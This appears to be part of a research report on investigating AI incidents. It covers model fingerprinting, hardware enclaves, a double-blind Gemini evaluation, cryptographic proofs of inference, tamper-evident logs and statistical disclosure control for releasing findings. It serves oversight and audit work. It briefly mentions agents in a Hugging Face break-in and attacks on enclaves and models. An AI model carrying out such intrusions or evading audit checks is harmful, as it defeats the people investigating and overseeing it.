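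The simplest safeguard is for the company to calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of each model version when it goes live and give that fingerprint to someone outside. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights. If every log entry also names the version, investigators can later calculate the fingerprint of the model they are offered and compare it with the one recorded for that version. The company should also fingerprint the system prompt, numerical precision and other settings, because they can change how the same weights behave.

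Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a fuller record for funding agencies that use AI to score applications. For each application, the system would sign and date a record containing the result and fingerprints of the original document, the cleaned-up text the model received, and the model with its scoring rules. An unsuccessful applicant could then check that the agency had used the approved model on the unaltered application. A similar record of each chatbot reply would settle many arguments about an incident. Bicakci stresses that such a record would show which model made a decision but not whether the decision was good.

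Without a fingerprint from the time, investigators can still compare the candidates. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so they can feed the recorded conversation to two versions, A and B, and see which one makes the recorded reply more likely. They multiply together the ratios for each token *t*:

likelihood ratio = ∏ P_A(*t* | all earlier text) ÷ P_B(*t* | all earlier text)

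Small differences in token probability compound over a long reply. If the tokens are on average 1 per cent more probable under version A than under version B, a 1,000-token reply is about 21,000 times more probable under A, because 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000. But the test requires the exact text that the model received, including the hidden system prompt, and can only distinguish between the versions that the company offers. It would also fail if the company had used one of those versions to write a false reply and put it in the log.

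Song notes that more exact methods, such as rerunning the model with the same random seed, require the weights, the full text and the seed, which customers of a closed model never have. Investigators could use all three if the comparison ran on a machine that kept the weights hidden from them.

### How a hardware enclave works

A hardware enclave is one way to build such a machine. It can hold the company's weights and the investigators' prompts together without showing either side what the other has supplied. (Engineers often call it a trusted execution environment, but it has nothing to do with the trusted research environments that health services run.) Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an enclave works, which comes down to six steps:

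1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone who examined the memory would see only encrypted data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.
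3. Each layer of software measures the next before starting it, from the chip's basic software up to the program that runs the model. A measurement is a cryptographic fingerprint of the software.
4. The chip signs a report of all the measurements, which is called an attestation. The report includes a number that the person asking has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. It also contains a key for sending encrypted data to that particular enclave.
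5. Each party compares the measurements with the ones it expects. If the source code is public and always produces an identical program, the party can build the software itself and calculate the right values. It can also rely on somebody else who has done so.
6. Only if every measurement matches does the company send its weights and the investigators send their prompts.

Everyone still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because it controls the certificates and outsiders cannot inspect or rebuild the lowest layers of its software. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the manufacturer to break the protection, which makes an enclave much safer than an ordinary rented computer. But an attestation shows only which software is running. The chip will sign the report even if that software has a flaw or a hidden instruction to copy the prompts elsewhere, so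 someone the investigators trust has to read the code.

Enclaves have also had security flaws. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites several published attacks, and some attacks require physical access to the machine. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that the stated protection of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. Users can refuse to work with chips whose software is out of date, but this doesn't protect against a flaw that nobody has fixed.

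Housing the machine in a data centre that belongs to neither the company under investigation nor the investigators would be safer for both. If the company houses it, the company has physical access and a motive to learn what the investigators are testing, but it has to worry about the security of its weights if the investigators do.

### A test of Gemini that hid the questions from Google

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced an evaluation in which the testers could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the testers' questions. Previously, testers had to send their questions to the company or persuade it to hand over the weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the risk of sharing test questions to that of an exam leaking. If the questions leak, a later model may train on them and get a high score that means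 little.

The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI companies, ran the first test. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second, using private prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

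The enclave was a single Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined, managed the exchange. Each side uploaded its files and code, and no code could run until both had approved it. The parties chose in advance who would receive the results.

Approving code is difficult when the code is secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if the software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. A hidden passage could multiply two tables of numbers, for example, but could not open a network connection. The testers would know that the passage could not send their questions to anyone, even without knowing exactly what it calculated.

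The pilot did not fully achieve this. Google's software for running Gemini included proprietary functions, and the team decided that replacing them would take too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list, and it knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders could not build identical copies of the enclave's operating system because the build process used private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

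AVERI's assurance that Google could not see the questions depended partly on Google. This is a reasonable compromise for protecting a benchmark, since both sides want it to stay secret. The same assurance would be much weaker in an investigation of Google, because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. Investigators should insist that another organisation run the cloud and vouch for the enclave.

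Trask and colleagues say that the enclave adds less than 5 per cent to the computing required. They take this figure from a 2023 Nvidia post, not from measurements of the pilot. The figure is plausible for a model on one chip, but an investigator shouldn't use it to budget for a large model.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither group of testers saw the weights, and Google saw neither their prompts nor the model's responses. How much detail the testers received is less clear. A diagram in the technical report shows only totals leaving the enclave, but according to the description of the experiment, AVERI decrypted the outputs and its staff graded them, so AVERI seems to have read individual replies. The report gives no scores, so the public learned that the method can work but not how safely Gemini answered.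 The participants wrote the published accounts themselves.

The UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic had tried a much smaller version in 2024, testing GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. OpenMined says the test helped identify missing security features but did not achieve its main aim, because the model and the data were already public. If the enclave had failed, nobody would have lost anything. In 2026 both sides had something to lose, which is a more important advance than using a better model.

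Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review had replaced computing power as the main difficulty. Most of that work, like vetting investigators, can happen before an incident. Investigators also need secrecy for less time than benchmark owners do, because they usually have to hide their questions only until they finish testing.

### Tying an audit result to one model

After an audit, a company could deploy a different model from the one that passed. Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge designed a system to prevent this. The company loads its model into an enclave and the auditor adds test code and data. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall result, with an attestation that ties it to fingerprints of the model, the code and the data. This goes into a public log, while the weights and the test questions stay secret.

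Users can then talk to the model in another enclave, which checks that the weights match the fingerprint in the log and stops if they do not. Each reply comes with an attestation linking the model, prompt, reply and audit result. Every session starts with empty memory, so one user's prompts cannot carry over to the next user. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records to prove in court after an accident that the car had been running the model that passed the audit.

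Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Their enclave could not use a graphics processor, the type of chip that normally runs AI models, so it produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with about 200 on a graphics processor. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on the graphics processor, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave and $5.80 in the enclave. The switch to an ordinary processor therefore multiplied the cost by about 22, and the enclave slightly more than doubled it again. They expect that a version using graphics processors with enclave support could reduce the total overhead to about five times.

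The prototype also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version, although part of the difference arose because the two versions could process different amounts of text. Compression would be a serious problem in an incident investigation because, if the compressed model behaved safely, investigators could not tell whether the original would have done the same.

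Running the audit on chips from several manufacturers would let outsiders choose which attestation to trust, but it would also put the weights at greater risk, because a flaw in any one chip could expose them. Investigators could reduce this risk by using a second manufacturer's chip only for a few decisive tests.

### Cryptographic proofs of a model's output

Cryptographic proofs offer similar assurance without relying on a chip's manufacturer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains how a provider can commit to a model, which fixes its weights without revealing them, and then prove that a particular response came from it. In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns that the claim is true but nothing else about the weights.

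The provider turns the model's calculations into equations between whole numbers. It commits to all the intermediate values, so that it cannot change them later, and the checker tests the equations at random points. In the simplest case, each side of an equation is a polynomial, an expression such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1. Two different polynomials whose highest power is *d* can agree at no more than *d* values of *x*. If the checker chooses *x* at random from *N* possible values, then:

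probability that a false equation passes ≤ *d* ÷ *N*

The system in Solberg's paper uses about 2¹²⁴ possible values for most of its checks. Solberg calculates that a cheat would have about a 1 in 10³¹ chance of succeeding at any step. Checking is therefore very reliable, but preparing the proof takes a lot of computation because the proof has to account for every multiplication and rounding.

The computation needed has fallen quickly. In 2024 a leading system took up to fifteen minutes for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, working with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, released FlashProve, which handles a model about thirty times as large. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports its performance. Solberg, of the company MoonMath.ai, published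 a competing system called Sable in the same month. Song, an independent researcher, published FlashProve-Next, which is not an Anthropic project despite its name.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion parameters | Qwen3-0.6B: 0.6 billion parameters |
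| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one processor | About 450 seconds for a proof |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times | No comparable figure |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB | About 8 MB |
| Does it hide the weights? | Yes | No | It aims to, but part of the security argument is unfinished |
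| What a proof covers | By default, one token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens | A whole reply, with texts of up to 16,384 tokens | A random sample of the calculations |

A start-up called Attestable, which is separate from the Cambridge project, claims to run a model with 31 billion parameters at 53 tokens a second. According to noze, nobody outside the company could repeat the test.

These costs are too high for a company to prove every reply, but an investigation may need proofs for only a few hundred. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. A FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds to check, and committing to a new model is a one-time step that takes about 39 minutes. The harder problem is that the proof may not be about the model that users received.

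FlashProve and Sable use whole-number versions of a model because ordinary AI software rounds its calculations slightly differently from one run to the next. The whole-number version usually picks the same next token as the original, but not always. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version differed at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4 per cent in another. Sable's version differed at 13.7 per cent. Even at the lowest of these rates, a 500-token passage would contain about 34 differences. A company that had served the ordinary version would therefore often be unable to prove that this version produced a particular reply, even if it did.

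Sable avoids this problem if the company serves the whole-number version to users from the start, though that version is somewhat less accurate. Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public, because Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights. FlashProve protects the weights but checks less. It does not check the random choice of tokens, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short as a complete one. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not guarantee that FlashProve's paper, computer-checked proofs and code all match.

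In FlashProve-Next, the company serves its ordinary model and records the calculations as they happen. Afterwards it proves that a random sample of those calculations falls within normal rounding error.

When half the calculations are wrong, ten random checks catch the problem 99.9 per cent of the time. In the strictest version, Song uses at least 105 checks of each of three kinds, to defeat a provider that keeps retrying until it gets a sample that passes. This works well for catching a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but is much less useful for an incident that depends on one sentence. By default, Song guarantees detection only when at least half the tokens, or half the computing in one category, break the rules. If someone altered one token in a 1,000-token reply, 105 checks would find it only about 10 per cent of the time.

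*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade, in which checking only a sample cuts the proving time for a model with 7 billion parameters from minutes to milliseconds. Investigators could use sampled proofs to screen a large set of replies, then ask for complete proofs of the few that matter most.

### Testing that changes course

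The enclave projects ran tests the evaluators had chosen beforehand, and the Cambridge system returns only one overall result. But an investigator needs to read a strange reply, think of a new explanation and test it straight away. If both sides have to approve new code each time, the work will be slow, and the company may learn from the code what the investigators suspect.

It would be better to approve a flexible testing program once. Investigators could then send any prompt, remove parts of a conversation, change the settings and read selected internal measurements without asking again. The company could reasonably limit how much data leaves the enclave, because enough internal measurements might let someone reconstruct parts of the model. The investigators or a neutral body should also pay for the enclave and launch it, because in the design that Trask and colleagues describe, whoever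 launches the enclave can turn it off.

The size of the model is a bigger obstacle. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for the weights alone. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their system to groups of machines, but have not yet shown that this works. Song also points out that this kind of attestation does not cover Google's and Amazon's own AI chips, so a company that normally uses those would have to adapt its model to other hardware.

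Agents are even harder to examine in an enclave, because its software has to restrict messages to the outside world. To recreate the Hugging Face break-in, investigators would need to simulate the internet and the shared server inside the enclave. For now, investigators can test a small chatbot in an enclave, but for a large model or a group of agents they will probably need a supervised connection to the company's own systems.

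### Records from before the incident

Even with better hardware, enclaves and cryptographic proofs cannot show that an old log is genuine if nobody recorded anything at the time to check it against. Suppose a company finds a conversation from April in its files and proves in November that its model produces the recorded reply. The proof doesn't show that the user received that reply in April, or that the company left the user's question unchanged. Song makes the related point that a proof shows the provider has a valid record of a calculation but not which machine performed it. The provider could have done the calculation afterwards.

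A user's own copy of a conversation can help investigators check the company's records. If a family has the conversation on a phone, investigators can compare it with the company's log and then test whether the model would have produced those replies. But the copy cannot reveal safety-filter scores that someone removed from the company's records, because users never saw them. And no number of valid proofs can show that the company has handed over every conversation.

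The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes collecting evidence while models are running. Its system would identify each pass through a model and record when it ran and on what hardware. It would also require physical monitoring and repeating calculations on several kinds of trusted hardware, so it would take much more work than keeping better logs.

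As a far cheaper first step, AI companies could calculate a fingerprint of each conversation when it ends, covering its contents, the model version and the filter scores. They could then combine the day's fingerprints into a single code for an outside organisation to keep. An investigator could later check any conversation against that code. The check would expose later changes to the log, but it would not prove that the log was accurate when the company wrote it. If the company added a random number to each conversation before calculating its fingerprint, nobody could work out a short message from the fingerprint by guessing. The company could delete a conversation and its random number when the retention period ended, and investigators could still check the others.

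## Checking findings before they leave the controlled environment

Investigators who have read the transcripts and tested the model still have to get their findings out of the controlled environment, and a careless table can expose a person even if it contains no names. Statistical agencies call the work of preventing such exposure "statistical disclosure control". The UK Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) defines a disclosure as somebody recognising or learning something from released data that they did not already know about another person or organisation.

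### Who checks, and how long it takes

At the US research data centres, researchers check their own results first. Under FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024), they then submit the results with statistics showing how many people or firms each figure is based on. A local administrator reviews the request and passes it to a disclosure avoidance officer, who can approve most requests alone. The officer takes hard cases, such as results about very small groups, to a Disclosure Review Board. Researchers should allow at least eight weeks for a typical set of results, and staff won't speed up a review to meet a conference deadline.

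Researchers who want to release only the direction of an effect and whether it was statistically significant can use a quicker route, though they should still allow at least a week. AI investigators could do the same for an urgent interim finding, such as whether a safety filter was working on the day of an incident, and release the numbers later. FSRDC requires a full review of written notes, however, because prose is imprecise, and an incident report is mostly prose.

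Other facilities are faster. In Northern Ireland, the Honest Broker Service's *HBS Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026) allow up to 20 working days to check final health-data results and five for a conference abstract. ONS's *Service updates* reported an average wait of about 15 working days during one busy period. Statistics Netherlands' *Guidelines for microdata environment output* (2026) assign two checkers to each output and set a target of no more than an hour per check. If checks elsewhere also take about an hour, most of a three-week wait is time in a queue, which an incident investigation could avoid by booking checkers in advance.

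### Minimum counts and subtraction

The most common protection is a threshold, which is the minimum number of people or firms behind each published figure. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, remarks that a lot depends on it. Ritchie (2023), in *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*, explains that three is the only value with a clear statistical justification. If a total covers only two firms, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Most organisations now use five or ten, partly to leave a margin for error.

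A minimum count can fail to protect users' privacy when two tables overlap. Suppose investigators of a chatbot failure publish only counts of 10 or more. Their first report shows 12 affected users in a town, and a later one shows that 11 of them were adults. Both counts meet the minimum, but together they show that exactly one affected user was a minor. In a small town, a teacher or classmate may be able to guess who it was.

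Statisticians call this differencing. FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) calls the leftover group an "implicit sample" and requires researchers to identify every one they know of, including those arising from earlier releases or other people's publications. When the same statistic covers both the larger and the smaller group, the leftover group normally has to pass the tests on its own, which a group of one would fail.

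Rounding also helps. Under the Census Bureau's rules, both 12 and 11 would appear as "fewer than 15", so a reader couldn't work out the difference between them.

At Statistics Netherlands, researchers, rather than the output checkers, have to check new results against everything released before. This arrangement would be dangerous after an AI incident, because the company, outside investigators, a regulator and lawyers for the victims may all publish figures about the same people. One person on the investigating team should keep a register of every published figure and test each new one against it.

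The number of published figures matters too, because someone with enough totals can start to reconstruct the records behind them. The Census Bureau's review board must approve any release of more than 5,000 estimates from one sample, or of more than one estimate for every 30 people in it. Under the same rule, a report on an incident that affected 200 users would need approval if it included more than six figures.

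### Dominance

A total can cover hundreds of customers and still reveal roughly how much one of them used a model. Suppose a company's business customers made 1,000,000 calls to a model in a month. The largest made 900,000, the second 80,000, and all the others together 20,000. If the investigators publish the total, the second customer can subtract its own 80,000 and conclude that the largest made at most 920,000, which is only about 2 per cent above the true figure.

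The *p* per cent rule prevents this. Checkers remove the two largest contributions and see whether what remains is big enough to hide the largest:

total − largest − second largest ≥ (*p* ÷ 100) × largest

In this example the remainder is 20,000. If *p* is 10, the remainder would have to be at least 90,000, so the checkers would block the total. (One sentence in FSRDC's methods handbook states the rule backwards, but its formula is correct.) The Bureau keeps its own value of *p* secret because anyone who knew it could use a published total to narrow down the largest firm's figure.

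Some custodians use a simpler test, which limits the largest contributor's share of a total. Statistics Netherlands sets the limit at 50 per cent. The European Central Bank's *Pilot output control* sets it at 85 per cent and gives the example of three companies with sales of €90 million, €5 million and €5 million. Both limits would block the total of 1,000,000 calls, but they could allow a total dominated by two customers. If two customers made 480,000 calls each and all the others made 40,000 combined, neither customer's share would exceed 50 per cent. Each could still estimate the other's calls to within about 8 per cent, so a 10 per cent rule would block the total.

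### Current limits

The Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026) explains that ONS chose 10 as its default because that number protects a wide range of datasets and is easy for staff to check. Data owners can ask for a higher or lower number.

| | Census Bureau | ONS, for English education data | Statistics Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum count | 3; where the figures use tax data, 10 for a state, 20 for most smaller areas and 100 for a ZIP code | 10, with exceptions if the data owner agrees | 10 |
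| Zeros | Allowed | Usually allowed | Hidden, unless no other value is possible |
| Rounding of counts | Below 15 shown as "<15", then to the nearest 10, 50, 100 and so on as counts grow | To the nearest 10 for national and regional figures on children in need | One option for protecting small counts |
| Dominance | The *p* per cent rule for data since 1992 | ONS's standard checks | Largest contributor at most 50 per cent |

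Statistics Netherlands also blocks any cell of a frequency table that holds more than 90 per cent of its row or column. If a report showed that 98 of the 100 employees at a named firm had asked a chatbot about finding another job, their manager would learn something about nearly all of them, even though the count is far above 10.

Random noise can also protect small groups. The Census Bureau used differentially private noise after the 2020 census, according to its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). In June 2026 an order in the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* banned added noise in any statistical product. Brookings' *What's the noise* reports that the order mainly affects official federal releases. It would not stop AI investigators from adding noise, but noise is a poor fit for small counts because readers need to know whether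 an incident harmed three people or seven.

### Fixed rules and trained judgement

In a rules-based system, a table can leave the controlled environment only if it meets the limits. *Quantitative Data*, a guide for output checkers, says that producers of official statistics usually use this system because it keeps results consistent over time and between teams. Research facilities more often use a principles-based system, in which trained checkers start from the limits but can depart from them.

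Ritchie would allow an exception only if the result reveals nothing confidential, the detail matters to the researcher, and the researcher seldom asks for one. A checker can also demand more protection than the limits require, such as when the patients in a study would be easy to recognise. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) shows why context matters. A count of zero may reveal that nobody in a district earns above a certain amount, but a zero for cancer of an organ among people born without that organ reveals nothing, so a checker can let it through.

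Checkers need a method for making this judgement, or they may refuse whenever they can imagine something going wrong. Ritchie recommends that they start by assuming a result is safe, then look for a specific and plausible chain of events by which someone could use it to identify a person. Otherwise, he argues, each answered objection leads to another "what if".

Ritchie's presumption seems right for counts and averages. But it rests on the very low risk of most research statistics, so the opposite presumption is better for quotations from private conversations. He also assumes that nobody is deliberately smuggling data out, and relies on vetting researchers to prevent this. The copied records at UK Biobank suggest that AI investigators should not rely on vetting alone.

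Ritchie classes 90 per cent of requests as routine, 9 per cent as needing some judgement and 1 per cent as new. An AI investigation would have far more new requests, at least at first.

### Software that helps the checkers

Smith, Albashir and colleagues, in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, call output checking a major bottleneck in research on confidential data. Their project, whose name shortens to SACRO, built free software to do the routine part. Preen and colleagues describe how it works:

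1. The custodian sets the limits in a configuration file. The defaults are a minimum count of 10, a *p* of 10 per cent, and a maximum of 90 per cent for the two largest contributors together.
2. The researcher types an ordinary command in Python, R or Stata with the word "acro" in front of it.
3. The software produces the table, tests each cell and shows which cells failed and why. It can also hide them.
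4. The researcher removes, changes or keeps each result, and has to give a reason for keeping one that failed. (The example in the paper is "Trust me, I'm a professor!")
5. The software saves the results and a report on the tests, with fingerprints of the files.
6. A person reviews everything in a viewer that records each decision.

A pass means only that a result has met the minimum tests. The software does not compare tables with one another, so it would pass both the count of 12 users and the count of 11 adults. Preen and colleagues explain that the rules for such comparisons are often unclear and that the software would need to find all the earlier results. In an AI investigation, someone would have to check new results against the register of published figures.

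Five British research environments, including OpenSAFELY, took part in the project. DARE UK's *SACRO Midpoint Presentation* (2023) lists as an unexpected finding that output checkers vary widely in skill and experience. The team responded by linking each result to a description of its usual risks and possible remedies. Members of the public wanted the software to be "an extra pair of eyes" and not a replacement for staff, according to *SACRO*, a summary of the project.

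More extensive testing began after the project ended. Green reports in *Testing SACRO in the wild* that the software failed for some users because they had old versions of their statistics packages. It also couldn't interpret a common Stata command that prepares data and fits a model in one step, so users had to split the command in two. Users also needed clearer instructions. Green gives no figures for time saved or mistakes caught. SACRO is a sensible tool for an investigator's counts and simple charts, but its trials don't yet show that it makes releases faster or safer.

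### Trained models

Investigators may also want to release a model they have trained, such as a classifier that detects dangerous chatbot replies. This is riskier than releasing a table because a model can retain some of its training records. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores the records and compares each new one with them. A neural network can memorise unusual passages and may repeat one if a user enters the opening words.

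Even a model that never repeats a record can reveal whose data it was trained on. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, and an attacker can look for that extra confidence, which is called membership inference. If investigators trained a classifier only on conversations with suicidal users, learning that someone's conversation was in the training data would reveal that the person was suicidal.

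An average score can hide this danger. Suppose an attacker has conversations from 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the training data. The attack correctly picks out 10 per cent of those 1,000 and wrongly picks out 0.1 per cent of the others. It would pick out 100 people who were in the data and 99 who were not, so it would be right about half the people it picked. But its balanced accuracy, the average of 10 per cent and 99.9 per cent, would be about 55 per cent, which looks little better than chance. Before releasing the model, a custodian should attack it inside the environment and examine the attack's most confident guesses as well as its average score.

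Health-data environments require the same approvals for a model as for other results, and these can be demanding. In the Czech national health information system, staff and the data protection officer must review results from real records on technical, methodological, legal and privacy grounds, according to *Implementation of a National Synthetic Data Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analytical Workflows*. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* requires users to use only the methods on a separate list, and requires two trained checkers to review every result independently.

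These reviews were designed mainly for tables, and a minimum count of 10 is of little use for checking a neural network. The software from Preen and colleagues can only pass an unsupported file to a human checker with a warning. For models trained in controlled environments, they refer custodians to separate recommendations by Jefferson and colleagues. Some statistical agencies avoid the problem by restricting what researchers can take out. ONS does not allow model files, and Statistics Netherlands accepts only formats for tables, scripts and pictures.

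Investigators should usually leave a trained classifier in the controlled environment too. They can publish its error rates and training code, but not the data, and let another approved team test the classifier there.

### What AI investigators want to release

An incident report has to describe particular events, but the usual rules for releasing findings forbid this. Statistics Netherlands will not release figures about a single institution, even if the researcher removes its name. Some data custodians make an exception when the subject consents. Under one of the laws that govern English education data, a researcher can name a school if the school has agreed and the Department for Education has seen evidence of the agreement. A family or a hacked company could similarly consent to a fuller account.

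The table lists the main things investigators are likely to want to publish. "Established" means statistical agencies or software-security teams already use the remedy, and "proposed" means it would be new or has little history in AI investigations.

| Finding | Risk to users | Risk to model secrets | Risk to public safety | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation from a transcript | Wording or details identify the user or a relative | The model may repeat its system prompt | The reply may contain usable harmful instructions | Quote the model and paraphrase the user (proposed); ask for consent to quote more (established) |
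| Reasoning excerpt | The model may copy out a file or message it has read | Rivals learn how the model reasons | The text may work through an attack | Publish the shortest useful passage, paraphrase the rest and put the full text in a confidential annex (proposed) |
| Timeline | Exact times may match a news story or police record | Dates reveal unreleased models and training runs | Attackers learn how long an intrusion went unnoticed | Give elapsed times (proposed); delay sensitive dates (proposed) |
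| Count | Small groups and subtraction expose individuals | Totals reveal customers' usage or the size of tests | A high success rate advertises an attack | Apply minimum counts, rounding and dominance rules (established); give a range for attack success (proposed) |
| Chart | An isolated point may be one person | Exact values reveal internal measurements | Filter scores show how to stay below the alarm level | Group the points and release only a picture (established); remove the scale (proposed) |
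| Description of a weakness | Users remain exposed until the company repairs it | It may explain how safeguards work | Others can repeat the attack | Delay the details until a repair (established in software security); put the method in a confidential annex (proposed) |

Paraphrasing protects users, but it also allows the investigator to subtly change the meaning. A second person inside the environment should compare each paraphrase with the original and confirm that it is fair. The report should mark paraphrases clearly, as METR did with curly brackets. If the user's exact words are essential, for example to judge whether the chatbot missed a plain statement of intent, investigators should seek consent or put the words in the confidential annex.

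If the company limits how much reasoning can be published, as with the thirty excerpts in METR's report, the same annex can hold the rest. The annex is useful only if a regulator, a court or a second investigator can read it.

Elapsed times preserve the order of events without revealing clock times. "The filter raised its first alarm 40 minutes before the last message" is enough to show that the company had time to act. But if newspapers have reported when the last message was sent, readers can work out the time of every other event in the timeline. Checkers therefore need to search for public reports of the incident before they approve the timeline. If the time of one event is already public, rounding the intervals will protect the times of the others better than removing clock times.

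A checker can easily apply the minimum count to the wrong unit. The 377 self-harm flags alleged in the Raine case all came from one person, so the figure would pass a minimum applied to flags but fail one applied to users. FSRDC requires researchers to count distinct people, households or firms. No minimum was needed to protect the AI agents in METR's finding that between three and six of them had considered alerting a human, but a checker would still have to ask whether each agent had been working for a different customer.

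Charts and spreadsheets can contain hidden data. The Honest Broker Service requires each graph to be a flat file with no embedded data, and asks for the underlying numbers separately so that its staff can check them. Statistics Netherlands bans hidden rows, columns and tabs in spreadsheets. Even without hidden data, a chart of one user's messages per day is a record of that person's activity, and investigators should protect it as one.

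Findings about a model's weaknesses are the hardest to release safely. A software company can often repair a flaw and distribute the repair, but a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may work on several companies' models, and some owners of open models will never update them. Investigators could publish what the weakness lets an attacker do and which safeguard failed, while withholding the exact prompt. Any delay to allow for a repair should have an end date, or the company could postpone publication indefinitely by never finishing the repair.

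### A procedure for releasing findings

Investigators could put these protections together as follows:

1. Write as much as possible outside the environment. FSRDC already tells researchers to do this with any text that relies only on public information, because it leaves less to check.
2. List every remaining quotation, figure, chart and factual claim, with the records that support it and the reason readers need it. Statistics Netherlands requires a similar form for statistics. Extending it to sentences is a proposal.
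3. Test the numbers with software such as SACRO, then compare them with the register of published figures. The tests are established, and a register that covers several organisations is a proposal.
4. Try to identify the users. A language model running inside the environment could attempt this from the draft and from saved copies of public news reports. This is a proposal, and a failed attempt would not prove that the text is safe.
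5. Ask three separate questions about each item: could it harm a user, reveal a model secret or help an attacker? Anyone who objects should describe the chain of events that would lead to harm and suggest the smallest change that would prevent it. The method comes from Ritchie, but applying it to secrets and attacks is a proposal.
6. Reread the complete report after making the changes. A town in one chapter and an occupation in another may identify somebody whom neither would identify alone.
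7. Release the approved version and keep the full version, the annex and the record of decisions inside. The research data centres already make researchers leave a confidential technical report behind.

The effort is manageable. If two checkers each spent ten minutes per excerpt on 100 excerpts, about as many as METR's confidential version contained, they would need about 33 hours in total, or roughly two working days each.

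### Choosing the checker

Research facilities disagree about who should check findings before release. *FAIR by design (TRACE)* describes an environment with no built-in review system yet, where the data's owner reviews results by hand before release. In the Australian-style arrangement set out in *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)*, each project has a controller who approves its exports, and the project's chief investigator usually chooses that person.

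In a Greater Manchester health-records system, a second analyst had to check each export, but *The challenges of replication* reports that no technical barrier prevented unchecked exports. In NHS England's equivalent system, an independent team checks exports.

Nearly all of these checkers have little stake in what a study concludes. After an AI incident, the choice of checker matters much more, because a checker could withhold too much or release too much. An AI company suffers if a secret gets out and may benefit if an embarrassing finding is withheld. Investigators want to publish and may underestimate the harm of doing so. The Czech system, where the custodian's management must also approve final publication, would be a poor model for an AI company under investigation.

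The company does know things that nobody else can supply. A neutral checker may not realise that a harmless-looking number reveals the size of an unreleased model, or that a phrase in an excerpt comes from a secret training method. The checker could get this help without giving the company control:

- Before seeing any findings, the company lists its secrets. Each entry names a specific fact, who would be hurt by its release and when it will stop being secret. The checker rejects entries as broad as "information about monitoring".
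- A company engineer answers the checker's technical questions about individual passages. The checker mixes in passages from unrelated transcripts, so that the engineer cannot easily tell which ones support the findings.
- The company gets a few days to point out any secret that it forgot to list. It sees only the passages that might contain one, and the checker decides what to change.

This proposed arrangement has weaknesses. Engineers who know the incident well may recognise the passages anyway. A company could also leave a secret off its list to avoid drawing attention to it, then object at the last moment. The checker should allow a late objection if the harm is real, but record that it was late.

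The neutral side probably needs two people. Someone trained at a statistical agency would know that small counts, or the difference between two totals, can identify a person, but might not recognise a working attack. A security specialist might not notice that mentioning one minor among 12 users could identify that minor. Neither should depend on the company for future work, and the investigators should not be the only ones who choose them. Both should log what they changed and why. The *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* system keeps a copy of every exported file with its approval record, which would let a later reviewer see whether the checkers had removed a secret or a finding.

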